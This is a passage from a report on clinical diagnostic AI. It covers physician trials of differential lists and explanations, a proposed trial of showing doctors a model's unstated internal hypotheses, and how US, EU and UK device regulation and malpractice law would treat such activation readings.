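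The right diagnosis appeared in 36.1% of the lists physicians wrote without help, 44.4% of those they wrote with search, 51.7% of those they wrote with the model, and 59.1% of the model's own lists. The gain over search is good evidence that a list can bring a missed disease to a doctor's attention. But the physicians would have done better by copying the model's lists, so they must have left out some of its correct diagnoses. The scoring allowed ten guesses and nobody had to decide which diseases to test for, so the results don't show the drawbacks of a long list.

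A randomised trial of GPT-4 soon made the benefit look less certain, and suggested that access to a good model is not enough. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use the model with others who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that the model alone scored 16 points above the conventional group.

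Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues directly compared a list of possible diagnoses with a single answer in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (April 2026). They randomised 101 US radiologists to no AI or to one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short text and at least one scan.

| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often GPT-4 was right | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
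|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first, 80% for any | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five creates an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop looking for a disease that isn't on it. This is plausible, but the list's first diagnosis was also wrong more often than the other outputs, in seven of the 20 cases compared with four for the step-by-step reasoning. The figures for how often doctors followed wrong advice therefore come from different sets of cases. In the cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning. A regression that adjusted for the accuracy of the advice still favoured the reasoning.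 The evidence against lists is suggestive at best, and the model tested is now old.

### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that decision-support software give the evidence for and against each hypothesis the user is considering, instead of recommending an answer. He calls this evaluative AI. For the young man with chest pain, the software might list the sudden onset and the pain on breathing in as evidence for a collapsed lung, and equal breath sounds on both sides as evidence against it. The doctor could check each item at the bedside, which she cannot do with a score.

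Software that gives physicians evidence for and against a diagnosis is an attractive idea, but trials have hardly tested it. The scoring in the Goh trial and the Pakistani trial rewarded physicians for giving evidence on both sides, but neither trial tested software built to supply it. The nearest support comes from Xu and colleagues, who also ran their dermatology experiment with 153 primary care physicians. They recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis first, and that the software show conflicting features when it disagrees.

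The experiment gives mixed evidence for having physicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The share of "deferential" physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion and a written explanation came first, but final accuracy was about the same in either order. The measure of deference is also crude, because it counts physicians as deferential if they got no case right when the AI was wrong. Unaided physicians got only 11.5% of the photographs right, and each physician saw two or three wrong suggestions, so one who ignored the AI completely would still count as deferential about three times in four.

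The low starting accuracy also weakens the study's most reassuring result, that wrong suggestions barely affected physicians, because the physicians had few right answers to lose. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), which covers the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August, reports that physicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. In the preprint, however, the 8-point difference between that condition and the written explanations could easily have been due to chance.

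Showing advice early may also have benefits. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. Asking a doctor to commit to a diagnosis before seeing advice may protect her from bad advice but also make her less open to good advice.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

A display that appears on every case would also compete for doctors' attention with the alerts they already get. In a 2006 review of drug safety alerts, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of them. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many unhelpful warnings stop reading them carefully.

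Doctors should override false alarms, so a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. In the chest-pain example, 97 of the 124 flags were false, so a perfect doctor would override 78% of them. If doctors overrode 90%, they would act on only about 12 flags, and even if all of those were correct, at least 15 of the 27 men with a flagged collapsed lung would go home. A hospital should track how many correct alerts its doctors override. This is harder than counting all overrides because it requires following up the patients whose alerts were dismissed.

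### Showing a doctor what the model left out

Showing clinicians a model's unstated hypotheses could help them by prompting a second look at the case. The Google study supports this indirectly, since physicians who saw the model's list added correct diagnoses they had missed. But those diagnoses were in the model's written output, and the physicians had asked for them, so it is an inference that seeing a disease the model left out would help in the same way.

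The display could also anchor the doctor on a stray diagnosis, such as meningitis in the woman whose headache began at the gym. Wrong advice can pull clinicians away from a correct first impression, as it did in the mammography study. A note that the model represented a disease is weaker than a recommendation, so it may sway doctors less. But doctors might equally assume that software would not mention a disease without a reason.

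The trials described here all scored diagnoses, so none measured needless tests, but false flags would clearly cause some. If 1% of men with chest pain have a clot in the lung, scanning everyone flagged by a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would mean 108 scans per 1,000 men to find nine clots. Each scan involves radiation and injected dye. That may be justified for a deadly disease, but it is a much greater burden than a few extra chest X-rays.

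The display might also make clinicians trust the model more than they should. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning makes a model seem like a mind that people should defer to, and cite research in which even random explanations won people's trust. They want to discourage developers from showing users a model's reasons at all. That goes too far if seeing step-by-step reasoning does make radiologists more accurate. But Spitzer and colleagues also found that radiologists followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94.0% when it was faulty. This supports the worry, because it suggests the radiologists did not check the reasoning closely. A reading from "inside" the model might seem even more authoritative than its written reasoning, though nobody appears to have tested this.

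### A trial with a sham reading

A randomised trial could separate these effects. Every doctor would read the case, record a diagnosis and a plan, and then see the model's answer. Four groups would differ in what came with it:

| Group | Shown with the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Answer only | Nothing |
| Requested differential | Three more diagnoses that the model gives when asked, including dangerous ones |
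| Internal reading | The three strongest unstated diagnoses from the run that produced the answer |
| Sham reading | Three diagnoses from a run on another patient with the same complaint, presented as the internal reading |

If doctors shown the internal reading outperformed only the first group, they might have benefited from seeing any three extra diagnoses. Outperforming the sham group would show that the content of the reading mattered. If they outperformed the group shown the requested differential, that would justify reading the activations even though asking the model is much easier.

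*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* also used a sham, shuffling the explanations for an AI's insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. Experts first checked that none of the shuffled explanations was plausible by accident. In the proposed trial, the sham should instead come from a similar patient, so that it looks plausible and doctors do not recognize it. The doctors would work on past cases with confirmed diagnoses, so the deception could not harm anyone, and the researchers would explain it afterwards.

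Some cases should include a dangerous disease that the model's answer missed, and others should not, so that researchers can count needless tests. The readings should also sometimes be wrong. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a similar Japanese experiment, in which the AI's list of ten diagnoses omitted the correct one in eight of 16 cases.

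The main outcome should be whether the doctor orders the test that would reveal the dangerous disease. Suppose 40% do so with the requested differential and researchers want to detect a rise to 50% with the internal reading. For the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, the number of assessments per group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)$$

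where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, $m$ is the number of such cases per doctor, and $\rho$ is how alike one doctor's decisions are. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this comes to about 730 assessments, or 73 doctors per group and 292 in all. That is fewer than the 457 clinicians Jabbour and colleagues recruited, although allowing for differences between cases would raise the number. The trial should also record time per case and unnecessary tests, since a doctor who scanned everyone would score perfectly on the main outcome.

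If a display of the model's unstated hypotheses succeeds on written cases, that would justify testing it in live consultations, where doctors are still gathering information and can ask the patient another question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from static text, and instead tests a spoken assistant with simulated patients. The same setting would suit a test of the display.

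### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians may not want such a display. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts stressed technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next, and valued new insights that fitted the patient in front of them. A suggestion such as "Consider a chest X-ray, because a collapsed lung would also explain this pain" is probably closer to what they asked for than an activation score, and the software could show it without showing where the idea came from. The sixteen interviews date from 2024 and are too few to represent clinicians in general.

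The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors when they used AI. Hospitals may also do little to monitor these systems. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, nearly all of which had involved doctors in development and testing. None reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring was "entirely absent", but the studies may have left out arrangements that existed. A hospital that displayed unstated hypotheses would need such a mechanism more than most hospitals using AI, because someone would have to find out what happened to patients whose flags the doctors dismissed.

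## What regulators require of explanations

A hospital that wanted to show doctors a model's unstated hypotheses would also have to consider medical device law. None of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a manufacturer to read its model's activations. Manufacturers generally have to describe the software's inputs and limits and provide evidence that it works. Adding a reading of the activations could bring software under regulation from which it would otherwise be exempt.

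| Text | Status in December 2026 | What manufacturers supply |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision-support software | Law since 2016 | The basis of each recommendation, so that a clinician can review it |
| US guidance on that exemption | Current, not binding | Inputs, data, general method and validation results |
| US draft guidance on AI-enabled device software | Issued January 2025, not binding | Descriptions of the model and its data, performance results, plans for monitoring |
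| US discussion paper on generative AI devices | Comment period closed in October | Nothing yet |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Clinical evidence and instructions for use |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Due to bind medical devices from August 2028 | Accuracy figures, known limits, logs and means of human oversight |
| UK National Commission report | Recommendations only | Nothing yet |

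### The independent-review test

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests and sensors.
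- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency had issued the earlier version without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of that size.

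The models that Kale and Bajwa tested on X-rays would fail the first criterion, and a chatbot for patients would fail the third. A tool that gives a doctor a differential from the young man's symptoms and vital signs could meet the first three, so its status would depend on the fourth.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose and inputs, and by describing in plain language its general method, the data it is based on and the results of clinical validation. The output should also identify any missing or unexpected patient data. The FDA says it helps if the doctor can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's findings to the criteria in a practice guideline.

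A language model can easily write such an explanation. But the hint tests showed that the explanation may leave out what determined the answer, and the guidance contains no test for such omissions. The statutory criterion is what the software is meant to enable, so a manufacturer doesn't necessarily have to show that doctors do review the basis for its answers. The FDA adds only that some developers may need usability testing.

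The note "collapsed lung, represented but not mentioned" would do little to satisfy the criterion. The FDA expects recommendations to be based on information that clinicians can understand independently, and an activation score does not meet that standard. In one of the FDA's examples, software that summarises a radiologist's findings becomes subject to oversight if it bases a diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. Activation scores could well be such information, so displaying them might turn exempt software into a regulated device.

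A manufacturer might try to avoid this by turning the probe's reading into ordinary advice to consider a chest X-ray, with reasons the doctor could check. But if the software gave this advice only because of that reading, the explanation would arguably omit part of the basis for the advice.

### Emergencies and single answers

In an emergency department, the tool would probably count as a device with or without the reading. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also cites automation bias, which increases when people have to act urgently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined "time-critical".

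In its examples, the FDA does not intend to regulate a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from a few ordinary measurements, but it does intend to regulate one that predicts them within the next 24 hours. It likewise distinguishes software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain from software that does so after an injury. A model used for sudden chest pain seems clearly to belong with the urgent cases, but the same model might be exempt in a clinic that sees patients with a long-standing cough.

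Under the guidance, software that gives a single specific answer strictly fails the third criterion, but the FDA will not enforce device requirements if only one answer is clinically appropriate. For a differential diagnosis, the alternatives must be "highly improbable". Of the 100 hypothetical men with chest pain, 20 had something other than a strained muscle, so a tool that answered only "muscle strain" would not seem to qualify for this exception, even outside an emergency. The manufacturer could fix this by having the model print its full differential, which would not require reading any activations.

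### From one device to the next

For software that does count as a device, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled functions in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its training data, report performance in relevant patient groups, and plan how to monitor the device after release. The model description covers details such as architecture and inputs, and a manufacturer can supply it without knowing what any feature represents.

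Regulators treat a model's logic as desirable where they can get it. In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK regulator jointly published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. The agencies define transparency as clear communication about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The logic of a large language model is mostly unavailable.

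Generative AI poses further problems because the range of possible questions and answers is practically unlimited. In August 2026 the FDA sought advice through a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes no policy changes. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers obtain clearance, describes the discussion paper in detail.

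The FDA would first place each function on a grid. One axis runs from giving general information to acting without supervision, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could cause. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high even though the software only provides information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the ranking.

The manufacturer would then test the device on some or all of ten kinds of competence, depending on its use and risk. Several correspond closely to problems that researchers have found in clinical models:

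- whether the model's confidence is calibrated and it defers to clinicians when it should
- whether its differential is complete and it avoids closing on one diagnosis too early
- whether its answers survive repeated runs, paraphrases and changes in the order of information
- whether it recognises emergencies without sending everyone to hospital, which the FDA counts as a harm

All of these can be tested from the model's outputs. A model that represented a collapsed lung but answered "muscle strain" would fail the completeness test just as a model that never represented the collapsed lung would. Reading the model's internal representations might help the manufacturer find out why it failed, but the score would not improve unless the manufacturer changed the output.

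"Clinical confirmation" follows these tests and can range from a study of old records to a prospective trial. One intermediate option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs on real patients but its outputs are recorded and hidden from the people providing care. This would suit an internal reading well, because a hospital could compute readings for months and compare them with the patients' eventual diagnoses before any doctor saw one.

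Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's suggestion that manufacturers compare a device with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". The comparison could cover the combined performance of doctor and device where they work together. A display of unstated hypotheses would need to be tested this way, since it has no effect until a doctor responds to it.

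In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) describes these proposals as essentially verification and validation under new names. That seems right, and it means a manufacturer could satisfy them with a model nobody understands. An FDA advisory committee on generative AI had earlier recommended similar measures, including uncertainty estimates, error rates and hallucination rates. According to the FDA's record of a committee meeting, a speaker named Steinbrook wanted patient-friendly explanations and no "black boxes". Frederick Chen of the American Medical Association asked developers to disclose their data sources, training methods and known biases, which also does not require access to activations.

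There is little regulatory precedent. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics names one, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. But it describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, which may explain why the two sources disagree.

### Who should answer for performance

The FDA also asked how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others should divide the work of monitoring these devices once they are in use, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA's paper as a whole drew more than 500 comments.

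Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The American Hospital Association had taken a similar position in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which called for standards, scaled to risk, under which vendors and developers would evaluate their devices after deployment.

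The providers have a strong case on internal readings, because a hospital that uses a closed model cannot see the model's activations. But the developer doesn't know which patients turned out to have a collapsed lung. The hospital knows this or can find out by following patients up, so neither side could measure the reading's miss rate alone.

"Developer" can also mean either the company that trained the language model or the one that built a medical product on it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) emphasises that the device maker has to evaluate the finished device. The company that trained the model could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA for device makers to cite. The FDA's list of what to file includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare,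 and whether audit logs are available. This information would help a reviewer understand the model, but a device maker that wanted to run probes would still have to negotiate access to the activations.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the risk grid with some refinements, but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay useful tools or discourage investment. That objection would apply especially to a requirement to read a model's internals, because no method for doing so yet has a known miss rate for diagnoses.

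### The EU's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring explanations, but its main provisions do not yet bind makers of medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and the later one to medical devices, including diagnostic software sold on its own.

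Medical software is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis. Three articles on high-risk systems matter most here.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

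Under the words "where applicable", a manufacturer that built an internal reading into its product would have to describe it, but the article does not clearly require anyone to build one. The stated aim is appropriate use, and a full differential with tested accuracy figures would probably serve that aim better than an activation score. A lawyer could still argue for such a duty on the grounds that a hospital cannot interpret an answer properly without knowing what produced it.

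Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override it. It mentions available interpretation tools as a factor to consider. This is probably the best legal support in the three jurisdictions for reading a model's internals. But a reading that made doctors defer to the model would undermine the oversight the article requires.

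Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. For medical systems, it does not require the log to contain activations, or even the full text of each exchange. A log of times, users and error codes would not let an expert rerun the young man's case. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which could easily be too short if a patient complains later.

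Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only for the Act's own list of high-risk uses. Suppose a listed triage system ranked the young man as low priority and the hospital made him wait, with serious consequences. He could ask the hospital what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. He would not have this right if his doctor had used a diagnostic assistant that was high-risk only because it was a medical device. Even in the triage case, the hospital could answer by describing the system's recommendation and how the staff used it.

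The high-risk rules may change again before they apply to medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to make device law the primary framework. The Omnibus kept medical devices in the high-risk category, but the Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that the Commission can limit the Act's application where device law already has similar AI requirements.

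Until 2028, most of the applicable rules come from the Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers must validate their software, support its performance with clinical evidence and tell users about its limits. The regulation has no specific rules for a model's unstated hypotheses.

### The UK's recommendations

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to medical software, and since June 2025 manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor devices after sale. Further changes may follow from MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a report published in September on behalf of the UK's medicines and devices regulator. Its recommendations fall under three themes: proportionate regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the health system for managing AI safely, and "trust, transparency and predictability".

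The chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, write that any technology needs evidence of its worth, including its benefits, safety and downstream consequences. They also report that the public wants clear accountability and continued human oversight. By the chairs' standard, an internal reading of the model would also need this evidence, even if it were presented as transparency.

The emphasis on a product's whole life fits a wider trend. Harvey (2026) observes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use. Harvey expects this to bring conditional authorisation and monitoring duties, but warns that they will help only if someone enforces and pays for them. A monitor based on activations might help by detecting that a model was handling a new hospital's notes differently before enough patients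 had been harmed to reveal the change. It would have to do this better than a monitor that tracks the model's answers.

### Explanation or validation

The argument for explanations as a safeguard is that they can help a doctor spot a tool's errors in individual patients. If a tool is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, the doctor still doesn't know whether the man in front of her is among the other 50. An explanation might show that the model used the wrong age or gave no weight to his breathlessness. Congress evidently had similar reasoning in mind when it exempted software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations.

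Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known argument against relying on current explanation methods in a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which described them as a "false hope". A heatmap can show which part of an X-ray influenced a model, but not what the model found there. Doctors tend to assume that it found what they would have looked for. The explanation also only approximates the model's behaviour and can be wrong for any given patient. Ghassemi and her colleagues conclude that thorough validation in varied groups of patients protects people more directly, though explanations can still help developers and auditors find systematic faults.

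Their article was mainly about methods such as heatmaps. Internal readings of language models have a clear advantage over those methods because researchers can suppress a hypothesis in the model and see whether its answer changes, as they did in the preeclampsia case. But a doctor in a busy department cannot run that experiment, and she could easily over-interpret a reading, just as doctors over-interpret heatmaps. The trials of explanations give no general reason to expect that she would avoid this mistake.

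Stating the explanation's purpose resolves part of this dispute. If the purpose is to identify the 50 patients for whom the tool is wrong, researchers can decide whether to trust the explanation by validating it as they would a diagnostic test, measuring how many of those patients it finds and how many false alarms it raises.

Explanations can also suggest what to validate. In the X-ray study, restricting the positive images to patients without a visible chest drain showed that the probes' success was fragile. That validation test depended on someone suspecting the drains. An auditor who found that a model's "collapsed lung" features responded to drains would know to run it. This use of explanations seems more promising than showing readings to doctors, and it is compatible with Ghassemi and colleagues' argument.

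However, medical AI devices often have little clinical validation. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, Lunde (2026) linked 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials and 12 to peer-reviewed publications. Only 3 (0.2%) had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

The other 1,354 devices may still have been tested, because manufacturers submit performance data to the FDA that never appear in a trial registry or journal, and a search can miss studies that do not name the device. Accuracy may also be a reasonable test for a tool that measures an organ on a scan. But accuracy alone cannot show that patients benefit, especially from a diagnostic assistant whose effect depends on a doctor's decisions. Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* quotes researchers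 who point out that FDA clearance does not necessarily require improved clinical outcomes.

Coleman (2026) cites some evidence that this gap matters, a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which companies were more likely to recall AI devices that lacked clinical validation. This is a correlation, and companies that skip validation may also be less careful in other ways. Still, the most relevant kind of validation is rare, which is a problem for anyone who prefers validation to explanation. Explanations cannot replace that validation, because a model's answers can be well explained and still leave patients no better off.

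### Validating the reading tool

A manufacturer that built an internal reading into a clinical device would almost certainly have to validate the reading too. According to Innolitics, the FDA proposes in its discussion paper to evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured". That includes a reading shown on the doctor's screen. The same reasoning should apply to a background monitor that selects which cases a reviewer sees, because it also affects care. A reading that an expert makes years later to investigate a case probably falls outside device law, because nobody uses it to diagnose or treat the patient.

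What the manufacturer would have to prove depends on what it claims. The message "the model represented a collapsed lung" is a claim about the model, so the manufacturer would need evidence that the tool reports the model's hypotheses correctly. If the message is "check for a collapsed lung", the claim is about the patient. The manufacturer would then have to show that the alarm identifies men who have the condition and that doctors make better decisions when they see it, but not that the model ever considered the diagnosis. Regulation therefore gives manufacturers a reason to sell internal readings as alarms rather than as explanations.

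Model updates are likely to cause the most trouble. If the developer retrains the model, a probe fitted to the old version may no longer detect a collapsed lung but will still produce scores, with no visible sign of failure. The FDA has asked for advice on updates by outside model developers. One option is to repeat the original tests after each change. A manufacturer can also use a predetermined change control plan to agree with the FDA in advance on which changes it may make and how it will test them.

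The number of cases needed for each test is manageable but not small. To estimate a sensitivity $s$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, a manufacturer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

patients who have the disease. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this comes to about 138 men with a collapsed lung. At the 3% rate in the chest-pain example, the manufacturer would have to follow about 4,600 men to find them. It could rerun their saved notes through each new version of the model, which would be much cheaper than recruiting new patients. But if it also used those notes to refit the probe, the measured sensitivity would look better than it really was.

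## What inspectable internals could mean for liability

When a medical device harms a patient, courts decide who pays. Suppose a 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden pain in his chest and back. The hospital's AI tool answers that he probably has acid reflux and recommends an antacid. The doctor agrees and sends him home, and he dies that night of an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. A stored record of the tool's internals during that run shows that features for aortic dissection were active, although its answer never mentioned the condition.

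Existing law on negligence, product liability and medical records suggests that a reading of the model's activations would prove less than the family's lawyer hopes. The lawyer may want to tell a jury that the AI knew the diagnosis, but no reported case appears to have been decided on a model's activations, so nobody can be sure how a court would respond.

### What the family would have to prove

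*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Courts used to judge a breach mainly by what doctors customarily did, but now more often judge it by what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether the doctor met that standard after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on a court-appointed expert.

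If the doctor never saw the reading, it isn't evidence of what she knew. Sudden pain that reaches the back is a recognised warning sign of aortic dissection, so the family may have a good case against her without it. The reading would matter more if her screen had displayed "aortic dissection, represented but not mentioned" and she had dismissed it.

Even then, the warning might have been weak. In a made-up group of 10,000 patients with chest pain, 10 have a dissection, and the features are active in 8 of those 10 and in 500 of the others. The chance that a flagged patient has a dissection is

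$$\frac{8}{8+500} \approx 1.6\%$$

Dissection kills so quickly that a 1.6% chance of it probably justifies measuring the blood pressure in both arms, and perhaps a scan. A difference between the arms can be a sign of dissection. But a jury told that the AI had "detected" a dissection might imagine that the chance was much higher. The jury would hear only about a flag that proved right, because the 500 patients with false flags don't sue.

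The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it can also be negligent itself, for example in how it monitors its software. If it collected readings for months and assigned nobody to look at them, the stored record would help the family show that the hospital was negligent.

The family could argue that the developer's tool was a defective product, although US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm. Active dissection features show only that the diagnosis could be decoded from the model's internals. They might reflect a loose association between dissection and back pain, like the meningitis features in the woman whose headache began at the gym. To show that the model weighed dissection against reflux, an expert would have to suppress one diagnosis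 in the model and see what happened to the other. The family may not need that proof, because a tool that printed a full differential would have been a safer design whether or not this model represented dissection.

A developer also has a duty to warn of risks it knew or should have known about, and for medical products a warning to the doctor is often enough. One stored reading is weak evidence of what anyone at the company knew. A company review of 300 cases in which the tool represented a dissection but did not mention it would be much stronger evidence.

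The family must also prove that a warning would probably have saved him. Suppose there was a 60% chance that the doctor would have ordered a scan after seeing a warning, and a 75% chance that surgery would then have saved him. Each is more likely than not, but the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which is below the usual civil standard of more than 50%. Some US states presume that people heed adequate warnings, which would leave only the 75%, and some compensate families for a lost chance of survival. The reading does not help establish either the 60% or the 75%.

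The jury might never see the reading. Federal judges have to check that an expert's method is reliable before the expert can testify about it, and one factor they consider is the method's known error rate. No internal reading has a known miss rate for diagnoses. A developer could use this gap to argue for excluding the dissection reading, but would face the same objection if it offered a reading that found nothing in its own defence. A text explanation of the activations would be even more doubtful evidence, since such explanations often contain invented details.

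### How US courts obtain electronic evidence

Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other in a process called discovery. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a party inspect, copy, test or sample electronic data if the request is proportionate to the case. Most malpractice suits are in state courts, whose rules are often similar. Either side can also subpoena a company that isn't being sued, such as the developer of a closed model, and a judge can order confidentiality to protect trade secrets.

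Once a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. Under federal Rule 37(e), a judge can act if a party loses electronic data because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the data can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to cure the harm. The judge can impose harsher sanctions, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable, only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of it. A hospital that routinely deleted readings after 30 days, before anyone complained, would therefore probably escape sanctions unless another law required it to keep them. It could face them if it deleted the dissection reading after receiving a letter from the family's lawyer.

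Models complicate what counts as a loss. A missing reading may matter little while the text and weights survive, because together they produce the same activations again. Retiring the model version could hurt the family's case more than deleting the reading. The rule also gives a hospital that has never computed a reading no reason to start, because it has not lost any.

### Audit trails in malpractice suits

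The nearest precedent is the audit trail, a log of who opened or changed a patient's electronic record and when. It can contradict what people say they did. The legal publishing site JD Supra describes a lawsuit over the death of a twin shortly before delivery. A nurse said she had watched the foetal heart monitor throughout her shift, but the mother said she had seen the nurse only once or twice in eight hours. The audit trail showed that the nurse made most of her entries at the end of the shift. A log of AI warnings could similarly show that a doctor closed a dissection warning after two seconds.

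New York Appellate Digest's *Audit Trail, i.e., Metadata Showing Who Accessed Plaintiff's Medical Records* covers Vargas v. Lee, in which a patient lost part of a leg after surgery. The trial court refused to order disclosure of the audit trail, but an appeals court reversed it in 2019. The appeals court noted that federal and state law require hospitals to keep audit trails, and held that this one could show what care the patient received and whether his records were complete and unaltered. No comparable law requires hospitals to keep a model's activations.

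The case also shows how long evidence may have to last. According to the legal database Leagle, the order covered records from May 2012, almost seven years earlier. The hospital lost another appeal in 2022 (*Vargas v. Lee*, New York Appellate Division). Few developers are likely to keep a superseded model working for that long unless somebody requires it.

The dispute in *Estate of Richard M. Lasiw v. Pedro M. Pereira* (New Jersey Appellate Division, 2023) is closer to an inspection of a model. A widow's expert wanted to view her late husband's record on the hospital's screen, with hospital staff controlling the mouse. The hospital objected that its software had changed since his stay, so a live view would not show how the system had worked then. The expert replied that the underlying data should not have changed. The trial judge ordered the inspection and an audit trail covering almost a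 year after the husband's discharge, and the appeal court affirmed the order with modifications. The hospital's objection would be much stronger for an AI tool, because a retrained model can produce different activations from the same text.

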